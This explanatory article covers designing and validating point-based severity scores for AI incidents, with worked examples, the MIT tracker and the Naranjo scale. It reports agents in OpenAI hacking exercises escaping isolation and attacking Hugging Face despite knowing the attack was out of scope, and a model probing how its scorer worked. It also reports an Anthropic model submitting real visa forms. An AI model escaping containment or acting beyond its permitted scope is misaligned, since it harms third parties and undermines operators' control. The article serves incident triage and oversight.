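# Additive severity scores for AI incidents: how to build and validate them

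## AI incidents, triage and point scores

To calculate an additive severity score, a person or a computer program answers a fixed list of questions about an event and adds up the points for each answer. The total determines how urgently somebody deals with the event. Doctors have sorted patients this way for decades. Companies and governments that receive reports of AI systems going wrong now have to sort them too, and some already label incidents by severity. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that when OpenAI disclosed four more cases of misbehaving models in October 2026, it marked two incidents "critical", though it had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. A points system is one way to decide which incidents to label critical.

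An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, contributed to it or nearly caused it. Definitions differ mostly over whether to include events that nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, covers "harms or near harms", according to its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classes an event as an incident if it has caused harm and as a hazard if it plausibly could. For example, the monitor's June 2026 entry *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) concerns a government order that followed fears of misuse. The monitor did not class the event as an incident because no harm had occurred.

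US federal guidance of October 2026 defines incidents differently again. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anybody outside the developer is affected (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). An event that stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it is a near-miss.

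The broad definition is more practical for triage because the person who opens a report often does not yet know whether anyone was harmed. Finding out is part of the work that triage is meant to schedule.

### A break-in and twenty visa applications

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on a set of hacking exercises. Each agent (a copy of a model working through a task on its own) was supposed to run in isolation, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures are estimates from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation to work at OpenAI for six days. The records ran to more than a thousand very long transcripts,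 and the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They concluded that the agents in the exercises were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. According to OpenAI, the model that did most to drive the attack was an internal research prototype that it did not intend to release.

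In the other, far smaller case, Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer recounts that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said that the episode had not compromised any of its systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations and lists the submission of a sensitive form among several kinds of behaviour with "minimal real-world impact". Still, Anthropic discovered these incidents only in late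 September and told the State Department in October, about five months after the first application.

### Who collects reports, and how many there are

Four kinds of collector matter: public archives, automated monitors, regulators and the AI companies. They gather different things.

The AI Incident Database relies on press coverage and public submissions. It deliberately keeps its threshold low, asking people to submit any event they are unsure qualifies, in the hope that working through the candidates will produce shared criteria. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new incident numbers between May and July 2026. The two preceding quarters had brought 108, by Atherton's February count, and 109, by Atherton's May count. The increase does not show a jump in harm, because part of the summer batch came from one editor searching back through local reporting in Kosovo. Atherton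 warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors chose to research.

The OECD's monitor has no editor of that kind. The OECD describes it as an automated tracker of news coverage and has listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards. The AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,697 by September 2026. Both collections rely heavily on the press but differ about tenfold in size, which suggests that the count depends heavily on the rule for including an event.

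Regulators also receive incident reports, each under its own legal threshold. California already requires them from developers of the most advanced models, New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027, and the European Union's AI Office takes reports of "serious incidents" (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). In October 2026 the White House also demanded that AI companies disclose incidents immediately, though Curi and colleagues found no mention of penalties in its statement. The companies hold most of the information about incidents, since much of the misbehaviour happens in their own tests. In September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, and disclosed six more incidents with it (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). No common standard covers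 all these reports, and Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that transparency efforts will be unreliable without one.

The public archive may not need a formula to sort its incidents. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 figure had passed the 2024 total by October. But 148 new entries in three months is fewer than two a day, and a careful editor can read them all.

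By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents, according to sources quoted by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. The incidents varied in severity and included both failed and successful attempts, and most had caused no known harm in the real world. Triage has to find the few that need urgent attention. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about, and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

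That last phrase implies that somebody, or some model, ranked other odd behaviour as less severe than the four break-ins. A month later, Anthropic published a batch of cases, including the visa applications, that it considered "significantly less severe". Sorting reported incidents this way, by how urgently they need attention, is called triage. It does not determine who was to blame or what went wrong. It can fail by putting a grave case at the bottom, or by putting so many trivial ones at the top that investigators run out of time.

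Governments may also have more reports to sort if they widen mandatory reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training and internal use. There is a good case for this, because officials in California said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold.

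### Items, weights and totals

An additive score does the sorting with a sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is the answer to one question, called an item, written as a number. For a yes/no item, yes is 1 and no is 0. Each w is a weight, the number of points that one step on that item is worth. There are k items, and S is the total. People usually group totals into bands, which are ranges that get the same label or response. A cut-off is a total at which the response changes.

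A familiar additive score is the Apgar score for newborn babies, which the American anaesthetist Virginia Apgar published in 1953. Staff check five signs (heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour) and give each 0, 1 or 2 points. For heart rate, no heartbeat earns 0, a rate below 100 beats a minute earns 1, and 100 or above earns 2. Each sign has a weight of one, so the total runs from 0 to 10. A baby with a fast heartbeat (2), slow and irregular breathing (1), some bending of the limbs (1), prompt reflexes (2) and a pink body with blue hands and feet (1) scores 7. By the usual bands, 7 to 10 is reassuring, 4 to 6 is moderately abnormal and 0 to 3 is low, so one point less on any sign would move this baby from reassuring to moderately abnormal.

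A high Apgar score is good, unlike a high score on most severity scales. Staff usually take the score one minute after birth and again at five minutes. They start helping a baby who is not breathing without waiting for the first total, so even the Apgar score does not determine every treatment decision.

The example is an invented AI incident score with four yes/no items. No organisation uses it, and its only purpose is to illustrate the methods with numbers.

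- **A.** The incident affected more than one organisation.
- **B.** The system acted against an explicit instruction or limit.
- **C.** Nobody can fully undo the damage.
- **D.** Someone died or suffered serious injury.

Each yes earns one point, so S = A + B + C + D and the total runs from 0 to 4. In this example, the bands are also invented. A total of 0 or 1 means routine handling, 2 means a review within the week, and 3 or 4 means a review the same day.

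### Scoring the two incidents

A first attempt at the two incidents of 2026 looks like this.

| Item | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| A. More than one organisation | 1 (disputable) | 0 |
| B. Against an instruction or limit | 1 | 1 (disputable) |
| C. Damage not fully undoable | 1 (disputable) | 0 |
| D. Death or serious injury | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **1** |

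The break-in gets a same-day review and the visa applications get routine handling, which is roughly the order most people would choose. Mills reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the break-in the most severe incident the company has seen. But three of the eight answers could have been the opposite.

For the break-in, the answer to item A depends on whether any organisation besides Hugging Face, which was clearly affected, also counts as affected. Hugging Face said that the agents had launched part of the attack from a sandbox, a closed-off space for running code, on a third party's infrastructure. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the chief technology officer of the cloud company Modal, who said that its platform "was not compromised in any way" and that a customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet. A rater who thinks that using the customer's sandbox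 affected the customer will answer yes, while one who requires damage will answer no. The item's wording also doesn't make clear whether OpenAI, as the developer, counts as an affected organisation.

Item C is harder to score. The table answers yes for Hugging Face because the company can rebuild its servers and replace its passwords, but cannot take back whatever information an intruder saw. A rater who requires proof of a lasting loss would answer no, which is also a reasonable reading of the item. Applied too broadly, the first reading would count every incident as permanent damage. For example, State Department officials presumably spent some hours on the fake applications, and they cannot recover that time.

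Item B is the hard one to score for the visa applications. The model was asked to complete a practice form and completed a real one. Whether that broke an explicit limit depends on the wording of its instructions. "Use the practice copy" is arguably a limit on where to work, but it is not quite the same as "never submit the real form". Item B is fairly easy to score for the break-in, because METR found agents recognising in their own reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

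Only item D has a firm answer for both incidents. Fischer and Presta note that the break-in led to no death or injury, and nothing about 20 unprocessed forms suggests any.

In total, the break-in could score from 1 to 3 points and the visa applications 0 or 1. If raters resolve every doubt about the break-in downwards and give the visa applications 1, the two incidents tie and both go to routine handling. Changing one answer is enough to move the break-in out of the top band. A scoring guide would also have to define a single incident, because a rater who treated all the cases in Anthropic's October disclosure as one incident would find several organisations affected and answer yes to item A.

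The weights matter as much as the answers. If item B counts double, on the view that disobedience is the most worrying thing an AI system can show, and the bands stay the same, the break-in scores 4 points out of a possible 5 and the visa applications score 2. The new weight alone moves the visa applications from routine handling to a review within the week.

A severity score must meet six requirements before anyone uses it to order a real queue. A higher total must mean more of whatever its users want to act on, whether that is harm already done or future danger. A point on one item must be worth the same as a point on another. The weights must be defensible, with data or with an argument. People who score the same report separately must arrive at nearly the same total. If a total comes with a stated risk, that risk must match how often the bad outcome actually follows. The score must also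 work on incidents that weren't used to build it.

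## What the score is meant to measure

The example score gives the Hugging Face break-in 3 points and the visa applications 1, but it is not obvious what the points measure. Item A covers how far the effects spread, item B how the system behaved, and items C and D how lasting and how grave the damage was. "Severity" can mean any of these, but also how bad the incident could have become, how certain the facts are, whether AI was a cause, or how quickly someone has to act. If a total mixes these without a stated purpose, nobody can tell whether it ranks incidents correctly.

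### Five quantities under one name

The most familiar meaning of severity is the harm that occurred. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran ten cases through a set of rules for deciding which incidents need international attention. In one case, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user, who later carried out a school shooting. In another, security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The shooting did far more harm, but the database exposure ranks higher on everything else. A criminal could have used the tokens to do damage on a much larger scale, the researchers had seen the data themselves, and the vulnerability needed fixing immediately. AI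 was also closer to the cause, whereas in the shooting case Gomez and colleagues treat AI as a possible means of detecting the danger, not as part of the causal chain.

Ranking the cases by the harm that could have occurred gives a different order. Two more of the ten cases show the difficulty. One is an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, which the authorities disrupted. In the other, thousands of people used the Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. The plot ranks first on potential harm because it could have killed people, but nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in it. The images had real victims, nobody doubted that they existed or that an AI system had made them, and more were appearing every minute.

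Strength of evidence concerns whether the event happened as described. Suppose an anonymous message claims that a hospital's AI dosing system gave three patients ten times the right dose this morning. The evidence for the visa applications is much stronger, because Anthropic reported them and the State Department counted them. It would still make sense to open the hospital message first, because if it is true, the harm is greater, more may follow, somebody must act within the hour, and AI is at least as clearly the cause.

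The visa applications also rank first on the likelihood that AI was a cause, because a model certainly submitted the forms. Another of Gomez and colleagues' cases is OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The evidence for that figure is good, and the possible harm and the need to act are both much greater than for 20 unprocessed forms. But ChatGPT has so many users that many of them would show these risk factors even if chatbots did not exist. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that a causal claim depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which sometimes cannot be known.

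Urgency is the quantity that changes fastest. By October 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face was three months old. It had done real harm and could have done more, and an outside investigation had left no doubt about the part AI agents played. If two customers then complained that a shop's chatbot had just sent them other people's invoices, the harm would be small, the evidence would be two emails, and the cause might be an ordinary database fault. The chatbot would still have to be dealt with before the break-in, because it might be sending out more invoices.

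Common definitions already combine several of these quantities. *Adding structure to AI harm* (2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, combines actual harm, potential harm and causation by defining AI harm as harm "(or potential for harm)" with a direct link to an AI system's behaviour. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, also accepts an indirect link. The AI Incident Database's definition also involves evidence, because it covers "alleged" harm. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) separates actual from potential harm, with three grades of actual harm (incident, serious incident and disaster) and two of potential harm (hazard and serious hazard).

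An incident score may still use several kinds of clues, but they must all be supposed to predict the same outcome. A doctor, for example, may combine a patient's age with a blood test because both help to predict death.

### What to check a score against

Medicine has an advantage because its severity scores can be tested against a later outcome. A hospital that scores patients with pneumonia can check which of them died within 30 days, and the results can show that the score is wrong. The record of who died does not depend on what the doctor thought on the first day, and two clerks who read it will nearly always agree. Death within 30 days is still an imperfect outcome, since some patients die of something unrelated and others survive because a high score got them into intensive care.

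There is usually no record that settles whether an AI incident was serious, so two people who disagree about the break-in can't look up the answer. Whoever tests the score therefore has to choose a reference standard, meaning an independent judgement or outcome to check the score against.

Counting deaths and financial losses comes closest to the medical model, but most AI incidents would score zero, including the break-in, which killed nobody. Counting also favours harms that are easy to count. California's law, for example, sets its thresholds at either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. Gomez and colleagues observe that a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both.

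Even a large, well-documented harm can be hard to count. Dutch officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues find it unclear when the incident began or ended, and whether it counts as one incident or one per family.

The score could instead measure the response that the incident turned out to need. This is closer to the purpose of triage, and it covers near misses, because an event that hurt nobody may still have required engineers to shut something down that night. But records show the response an incident got, which may differ from the one it needed. The first visa application got no response for months because Anthropic had not noticed it, and a false alarm may get a vigorous response. The problem gets worse once an organisation uses the score to decide which incidents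 get a fast response, because a high total then causes the fast response that it appears to have predicted.

That leaves a panel of experts who read the full investigation afterwards, without knowing the score, and decide how serious the incident was. A panel can weigh harms that have no price and can tell a needed response from a panicked one. Its decision is still a judgement, though, and experts disagree. It also takes a lot of work, because somebody has to carry out a full investigation first, as METR did for the break-in. Organisations mostly reserve such investigations for incidents that already looked serious, so the panel will rarely see a serious incident that somebody filed as trivial.

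### Incorporation bias

Letting a panel see the scores can also spoil the test, because the scores can sway its judgment in a way they could not sway an outcome such as a patient's death. This is incorporation bias, which arises when the reference standard includes part of what it is supposed to check.

Suppose 20 of 100 incidents scored 3 or 4 on the example score, and a panel that saw only the investigation files judged 15 of the 100 to be emergencies. If ten of those 15 scored 3 or 4, then a cutoff of 3 identifies 67% of the emergencies, and half of the 20 incidents at or above it are emergencies.

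Suppose the same panel now sees the completed score sheets and follows the total whenever it is unsure. It counts five more high-scoring incidents as emergencies and three fewer low-scoring ones. The score itself hasn't improved, but it looks much better because it now catches 15 of 17 emergencies, or 88%, and 15 of its 20 alarms are right.

The remedy is to hide both the total and the item answers from the panel, because anyone can add up four scores of zero or one. But the panel still has to know the underlying facts, such as whether someone died, and it will treat a death as grave for much the same reason that the score includes item D. So a score that passes this test predicts what well-informed experts would decide, which is a weaker result than predicting an event, as a pneumonia score does.

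### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, an existing severity scale, has all these difficulties. It covers the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so it depends largely on press reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, a large language model reads the reports on each incident and rates the harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in each of 13 categories. Ten of the categories come from CSET's work: injury and death, infrastructure damage, property damage, environmental damage, financial loss, toxic content, unequal treatment of different groups, breaches of people's rights, harm to democracy, and invasions of privacy. The tracker adds psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

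CSET supplied the categories, but in 2023 it left severity levels to future versions of its framework. MIT FutureTech, which publishes the tracker's website, later gave definitions of the five levels to experts in a forecasting study. The tracker's current wording may differ. Three of the ten original categories are shown below.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
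| 1 Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across society |
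| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Under these definitions, a life-changing injury counts as "minor" if nobody dies. A loss of $50 billion has no level, because level 4 stops at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion.

The ratings give another reason for doubt. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data from June 2026, which held 1,498 incidents and still used ten categories. The model had rated direct financial harm at level 1 for 1,166 incidents and at level 5 for ten. If level 5 means $100 billion or more, ten AI incidents have each cost at least that much, which is hard to believe. Either the tracker defines the level differently or the model has badly overrated some of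 the incidents.

Of the five quantities, the tracker's scale mostly measures harm that occurred. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original design, in which the model first summarised an incident and listed its harms, then rated them in a second pass. The second pass left out commentary from the news reports because Mylius had found that it led to errors. The tool gave a separate confidence rating for whether the reports contained enough information, which keeps the strength of the evidence out of the severity rating. The tracker does not add up the category ratings, and its MIT AI Risk Initiative search page can sort incidents by their highest rating in any one category.

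This makes some harms look smaller than they are. Gomez and colleagues found that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm to chatbot users reached level 4 in any category, although both scored 3 in several. Because the scale applies to individual incidents, it also does not capture harm that builds up across many events, such as lost jobs.

The tracker's makers say that the model agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. Their website still listed the article they promised in support of this as forthcoming in November 2026, and it does not seem to have appeared. The project's main page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, said that a systematic validation study "has not yet been completed". *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports good agreement between people and a model,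 but it concerns a different system and calls the comparison a "sanity-check".

The closest thing to the promised article is a pilot study in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated ten incidents separately, then agreed on consensus ratings. Several models matched the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. This is a low standard, because the reviewers' agreement on harm severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

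A deeper problem, closely related to incorporation bias, is that the reviewers used the same criteria and instructions as the model, read the same reports and were told to ignore anything else they knew. The pilot can therefore show that a model applies the scale much as people do. But nobody compared the ratings with a fuller investigation or any later outcome, so the pilot cannot show that a 4 on the scale is really worse than a 3.

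### The Naranjo scale: scoring causation by itself

Drug safety specialists have long scored causation separately from severity. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) describes different scales for whether a drug caused a reaction, how bad the reaction was and whether anyone could have prevented it. The Naranjo scale, from 1981, is among the most widely used for causation. It has ten questions, and a "don't know" answer always scores 0. The last column of the table shows the scores for an invented case, a child who develops a rash while taking an antibiotic and may also have a virus.

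| Question | Yes | No | Child's rash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Do conclusive earlier reports of this reaction exist? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |
| 2. Did it appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes, +2 |
| 3. Did it improve when the drug stopped, or with an antidote? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |
| 4. Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Don't know, 0 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Yes, −1 |
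| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Don't know, 0 |
| 7. Did tests find toxic levels of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | Don't know, 0 |
| 8. Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Don't know, 0 |
| 9. Has the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No, 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |
| **Total** | | | **4** |

A total of 9 or more means the drug was a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful". Here the drug is a possible cause of the rash. If the doctor could rule out the virus and every other cause, question 5 would earn +2 instead of −1, and the total of 7 would make the drug a probable cause.

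None of the ten questions on the Naranjo scale is about how ill the patient became. In *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021) studied 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital and found almost no relationship between the Naranjo category and severity (a rank correlation of 0.03, where 0 means none). The drug was rated a probable or definite cause in 56% of severe reactions and 51% of moderate ones. Murali and colleagues consider the lack of a relationship a limit on the scale's usefulness, since a doctor will avoid a drug that may have nearly killed a child whatever the causation score. But it is also the result one would hope for from a scale that measures only causation. The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because 89% of the reactions were moderate, which left few mild or severe ones to compare.

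Measured agreement between raters depends on who did the testing. Naranjo, Busto and colleagues (1981), in *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions*, had six doctors and pharmacists judge 63 cases. Agreement beyond chance was 0.21 to 0.40 without their scale and 0.69 to 0.86 with it. Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, had seven investigators apply the same scale to 40 cases involving children, and agreement was only 0.45. Neither team was neutral, because Naranjo and colleagues were promoting their own scale and Gallagher and colleagues were developing a rival.

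Gallagher and colleagues' main criticism is that nobody has ever justified the weights or cut-offs. They also found that unanswered questions lower the total. Some cases that all the investigators considered definite scored below 9 points, such as those of children whose white blood cell counts fell, with fever, after each round of chemotherapy.

In Murali and colleagues' data, the answers to questions 4, 6, 7 and 8 were each unknown more than 85% of the time. When all four are unknown, the total can't exceed 8, which is too low to classify the drug as a definite cause, whatever the other answers are. A low total may therefore mean that the drug probably wasn't the cause or that nobody ran the tests. Although the scale is meant to measure only causation, its total also depends on the strength of the evidence.

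A causation scale for AI incidents could borrow the better questions from medicine. Developers can often repeat an incident more safely than doctors can, by giving the same model the same input in a closed test. People working only from a public archive cannot do this, and Paeth and colleagues warn that even a developer may have lost the logs or changed the system. The scale should therefore record "don't know" as a separate result instead of giving it 0 points.

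### The outcome for the example score

The example score is meant to predict whether a panel with access to the full investigation would have called for an emergency response. An emergency response means that people drop other work the same day to contain the incident or warn those at risk. The panel decides yes or no on each incident by majority vote, without seeing the total score or the answers to the four items. It judges what the incident needed when the report arrived, regardless of how people actually responded.

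This outcome combines harm, potential harm and urgency, because all three affect whether to act that day. The scorer records the strength of the evidence and the likelihood that AI was a cause next to the total, but does not count them in it. Based on what is now known, a panel would presumably say yes to acting that day on the Hugging Face break-in and no to doing so on the visa applications.

The scorer has only the first report, while the panel has the whole file. An incident that scores 1 point can therefore turn out to have been an emergency, and these are the most important mistakes to find when testing the score. To find them, the organisation must also fully investigate a random sample of low-scoring incidents, even though most will prove minor.

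## When points may be added together

Suppose the message about the hospital's dosing system is true and one of the three patients dies. The system broke no explicit limit and only one hospital is involved, so the incident gets no points on items A and B. It gets one point each on items C and D, and the total of 2 means a review within the week. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody but scored 3, so it gets a review the same day.

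This order results from adding the points, not from any rater's mistake. Anyone who adds points assumes that the steps within an item are equal, that a point on one item is worth the same as a point on any other, that the importance of one item doesn't depend on the others, and that no harm is counted twice.

### What a sum assumes

Equal steps matter only for items with more than two possible answers. On the MIT tracker's scale for physical harm, as the forecasting study defined it, the dosing error would be at level 2 if it had seriously injured all three patients and killed none. A single death moves it to level 3, but reaching level 4 would take dozens more. Adding up the levels would give one point for each of these moves. The example score avoids this problem because a yes/no item has only one step, but item D therefore adds the same point for one death as for ten thousand.

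The hospital death ranked below the break-in because the items were weighted equally. With the weights left open, the break-in scores w_A + w_B + w_C and the death scores w_C + w_D, so the death ranks higher only if w_D is greater than w_A + w_B. Equal weights therefore imply that a second affected organisation and a broken instruction together matter more than somebody's life, a view few people would defend.

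Two incidents can be ranked without choosing weights if one scores at least as high as the other on every item and higher on at least one. The break-in, as first scored, meets this condition against the visa applications, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. Four yes/no items allow 16 different sets of answers, which form 120 pairs, and this rule ranks 65 of them. With ten yes/no items, it ranks only 11% of pairs. Real incidents aren't spread evenly over the possible answers, so the share in practice could be higher or lower, but with a long questionnaire the order of most pairs depends on the weights.

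The third assumption, that items don't interact, means that breaking an instruction adds the same amount whatever else happened. Suppose that emergencies make up 10% of incidents with only item B, 15% of those with only item C, and 60% of those with both. That would be plausible, since an agent that is both outside its limits and doing permanent damage may still be doing it. If only 12% of incidents with items A and B were emergencies, a total of 2 would cover two very different kinds of incident. An extra term can fix this:

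S = A + B + C + D + (B × C)

The break-in now scores 4 out of 5, and the visa applications still score 1. But four items form six pairs, and ten items form 45. Each extra term needs supporting evidence.

Multiplying everything isn't a safe alternative. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) judged a formula that multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequences inadequate for estimating the risk of terrorism, where the three are not independent. For example, attackers look for weak targets, so the threat partly depends on the vulnerability.

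The hospital case also breaks the fourth assumption. Nobody can undo a death, so every death earns the point for item C as well as the one for item D. Rewording item C to exclude deaths would remove the double count, but the dead patient's case would then score 1 and go to routine handling, because the double count was partly making up for the bad exchange rate. The MIT tracker's search page can sort incidents by their highest rating in any category, which avoids double counting but ignores all lower ratings.

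Counting one death twice is an error if the total is meant to measure the amount of harm. But if the total is meant to predict a panel's decision, two overlapping items can both improve the prediction, provided that the weights account for the overlap.

### Ordinal and interval scales

Numbers on an ordinal scale give only an order. The runner who came second finished before the one who came third, but the places don't show by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. The rise from 10°C to 20°C is the same as the rise from 20°C to 30°C.

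The objection to adding ordinal numbers is that the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of labels. Two invented incidents on the MIT scale show how. The first costs $2 million and exposes identifiable data on 50,000 people, so it gets a 3 for financial loss and a 3 for privacy. The second costs $200 million and exposes no data, so it gets a 4 and a 1. The first is worse, by 6 points to 5. If the labels were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, they would express the same order, because every level would still be worse than the one below it. But the second incident would then be worse, by 9 points to 8.

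The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out this distinction in 1946. He concluded that, strictly speaking, nobody should average ordinal numbers, and the same reasoning rules out adding them. Counts and medians are still allowed, because relabelling the levels doesn't change which incidents fall into each level or which incident is in the middle. The item-by-item comparison that put the break-in ahead of the visa applications is also allowed.

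Stevens also conceded that people who broke the rule often got useful results, and the pragmatic reply builds on that. The statistician Frederic Lord made the case in 1953 with a story about the numbers on football players' shirts, which are only labels. A statistician averages them anyway and correctly concludes that the first-year team's numbers are too low to be due to chance. On this view, what matters is whether the arithmetic helps answer the question at hand. The Apgar score is a medical example. It adds one point for going from no heartbeat to a slow one and another for going from a slow one to a normal one, although the first change is surely bigger. Babies with low totals still die more often than babies with high ones.

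For triage, the pragmatic side has the better argument, because a triage score only has to put incidents in a useful order and divide them at useful cut-offs. Suppose a panel found that the share of incidents that were emergencies was 2% for a total of 0 on the example score, 6% for 1, 18% for 2, 45% for 3 and 80% for 4. The score would still be worth using, even though the steps between totals are far from equal.

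However, further arithmetic on the totals would not be safe. At those rates, ten incidents that each score 2 would include about two emergencies, while five that score 0 and five that score 4 would include about four, even though the average score is 2 in both cases. A manager who tracked the weekly average would miss the difference.

The pragmatic defence also depends on someone having done the test. NIST, the US standards agency, came fairly close to doing it for the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. NIST compared the scores from the CVSS equation with the nearest set of scores that fully agreed with the recorded opinions of experts. The average gap was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40. The equation therefore fits the opinions of the people who maintain CVSS well, but this does not establish that flaws with higher scores go on to do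 more damage.

### Counting the ratings instead of adding them

Giudici and colleagues tried to compare kinds of AI harm without treating the MIT tracker's ratings as quantities. The model had rated each incident from 0 to 5 on ten categories of harm, separately for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that it inferred from the description. This gave 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 in all. Giudici and colleagues treat these ratings as ordinal, and state that the labels do not justify assuming equal distances between levels.

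Their first measure covers one category and one type of harm at a time. It is the area under a curve showing the share of incidents at or below each rating. For direct harm, malicious content has the highest value, at 0.359, and environmental harm the lowest, at 0.250.

The measure is meant to avoid artificial distances, but the curve places the ranks at equal intervals, which brings the equal steps back. If straight lines join the points, the area works out as

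(average rating + 0.5) ÷ 6

A category in which every incident was rated 1 would therefore get exactly 0.25. Environmental harm, whose ratings are heavily concentrated at the bottom of the scale, gets 0.2499 before rounding. Ranking the categories by this measure gives the same order as ranking them by average rating, a calculation not allowed under the strict view.

The second measure does avoid assuming equal steps between levels, because it never uses the level labels as numbers. It builds on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unevenly income is spread across a population, and the Gini index, which expresses that unevenness as a single number. A Lorenz zonoid extends the idea to several quantities at once. For each category of harm, Giudici and colleagues made a table with a row for each level from 1 to 5 and a column for each of direct, indirect and inferred harm. Each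 cell holds the number of incidents with that rating, and the index measures how unevenly the incidents are spread over the levels.

Unfortunately, the index also doesn't depend on the order of the levels, so swapping the rows for level 1 and level 5 would leave it unchanged. Environmental harm has the highest value, 0.461, because nearly all of its incidents are at the lowest level. The formula gives 0.462 when all incidents are at a single level, whichever level that is. Malicious content, which came first on the other measure for direct harm, comes last on this one.

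Giudici and colleagues say that a higher index value does not by itself mean greater severity, but they suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve a closer look when people set priorities. On these data, investigators would then look first at environmental harm, the category with the lowest ratings. The index describes the spread of the ratings, and nobody should use it to set priorities. The two measures also illustrate why it's hard to do without assumptions about distance. The measure that ranks the categories by severity assumes equal steps between rating levels, while the index avoids that assumption but no longer measures severity.

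### The US National Cyber Incident Scoring System

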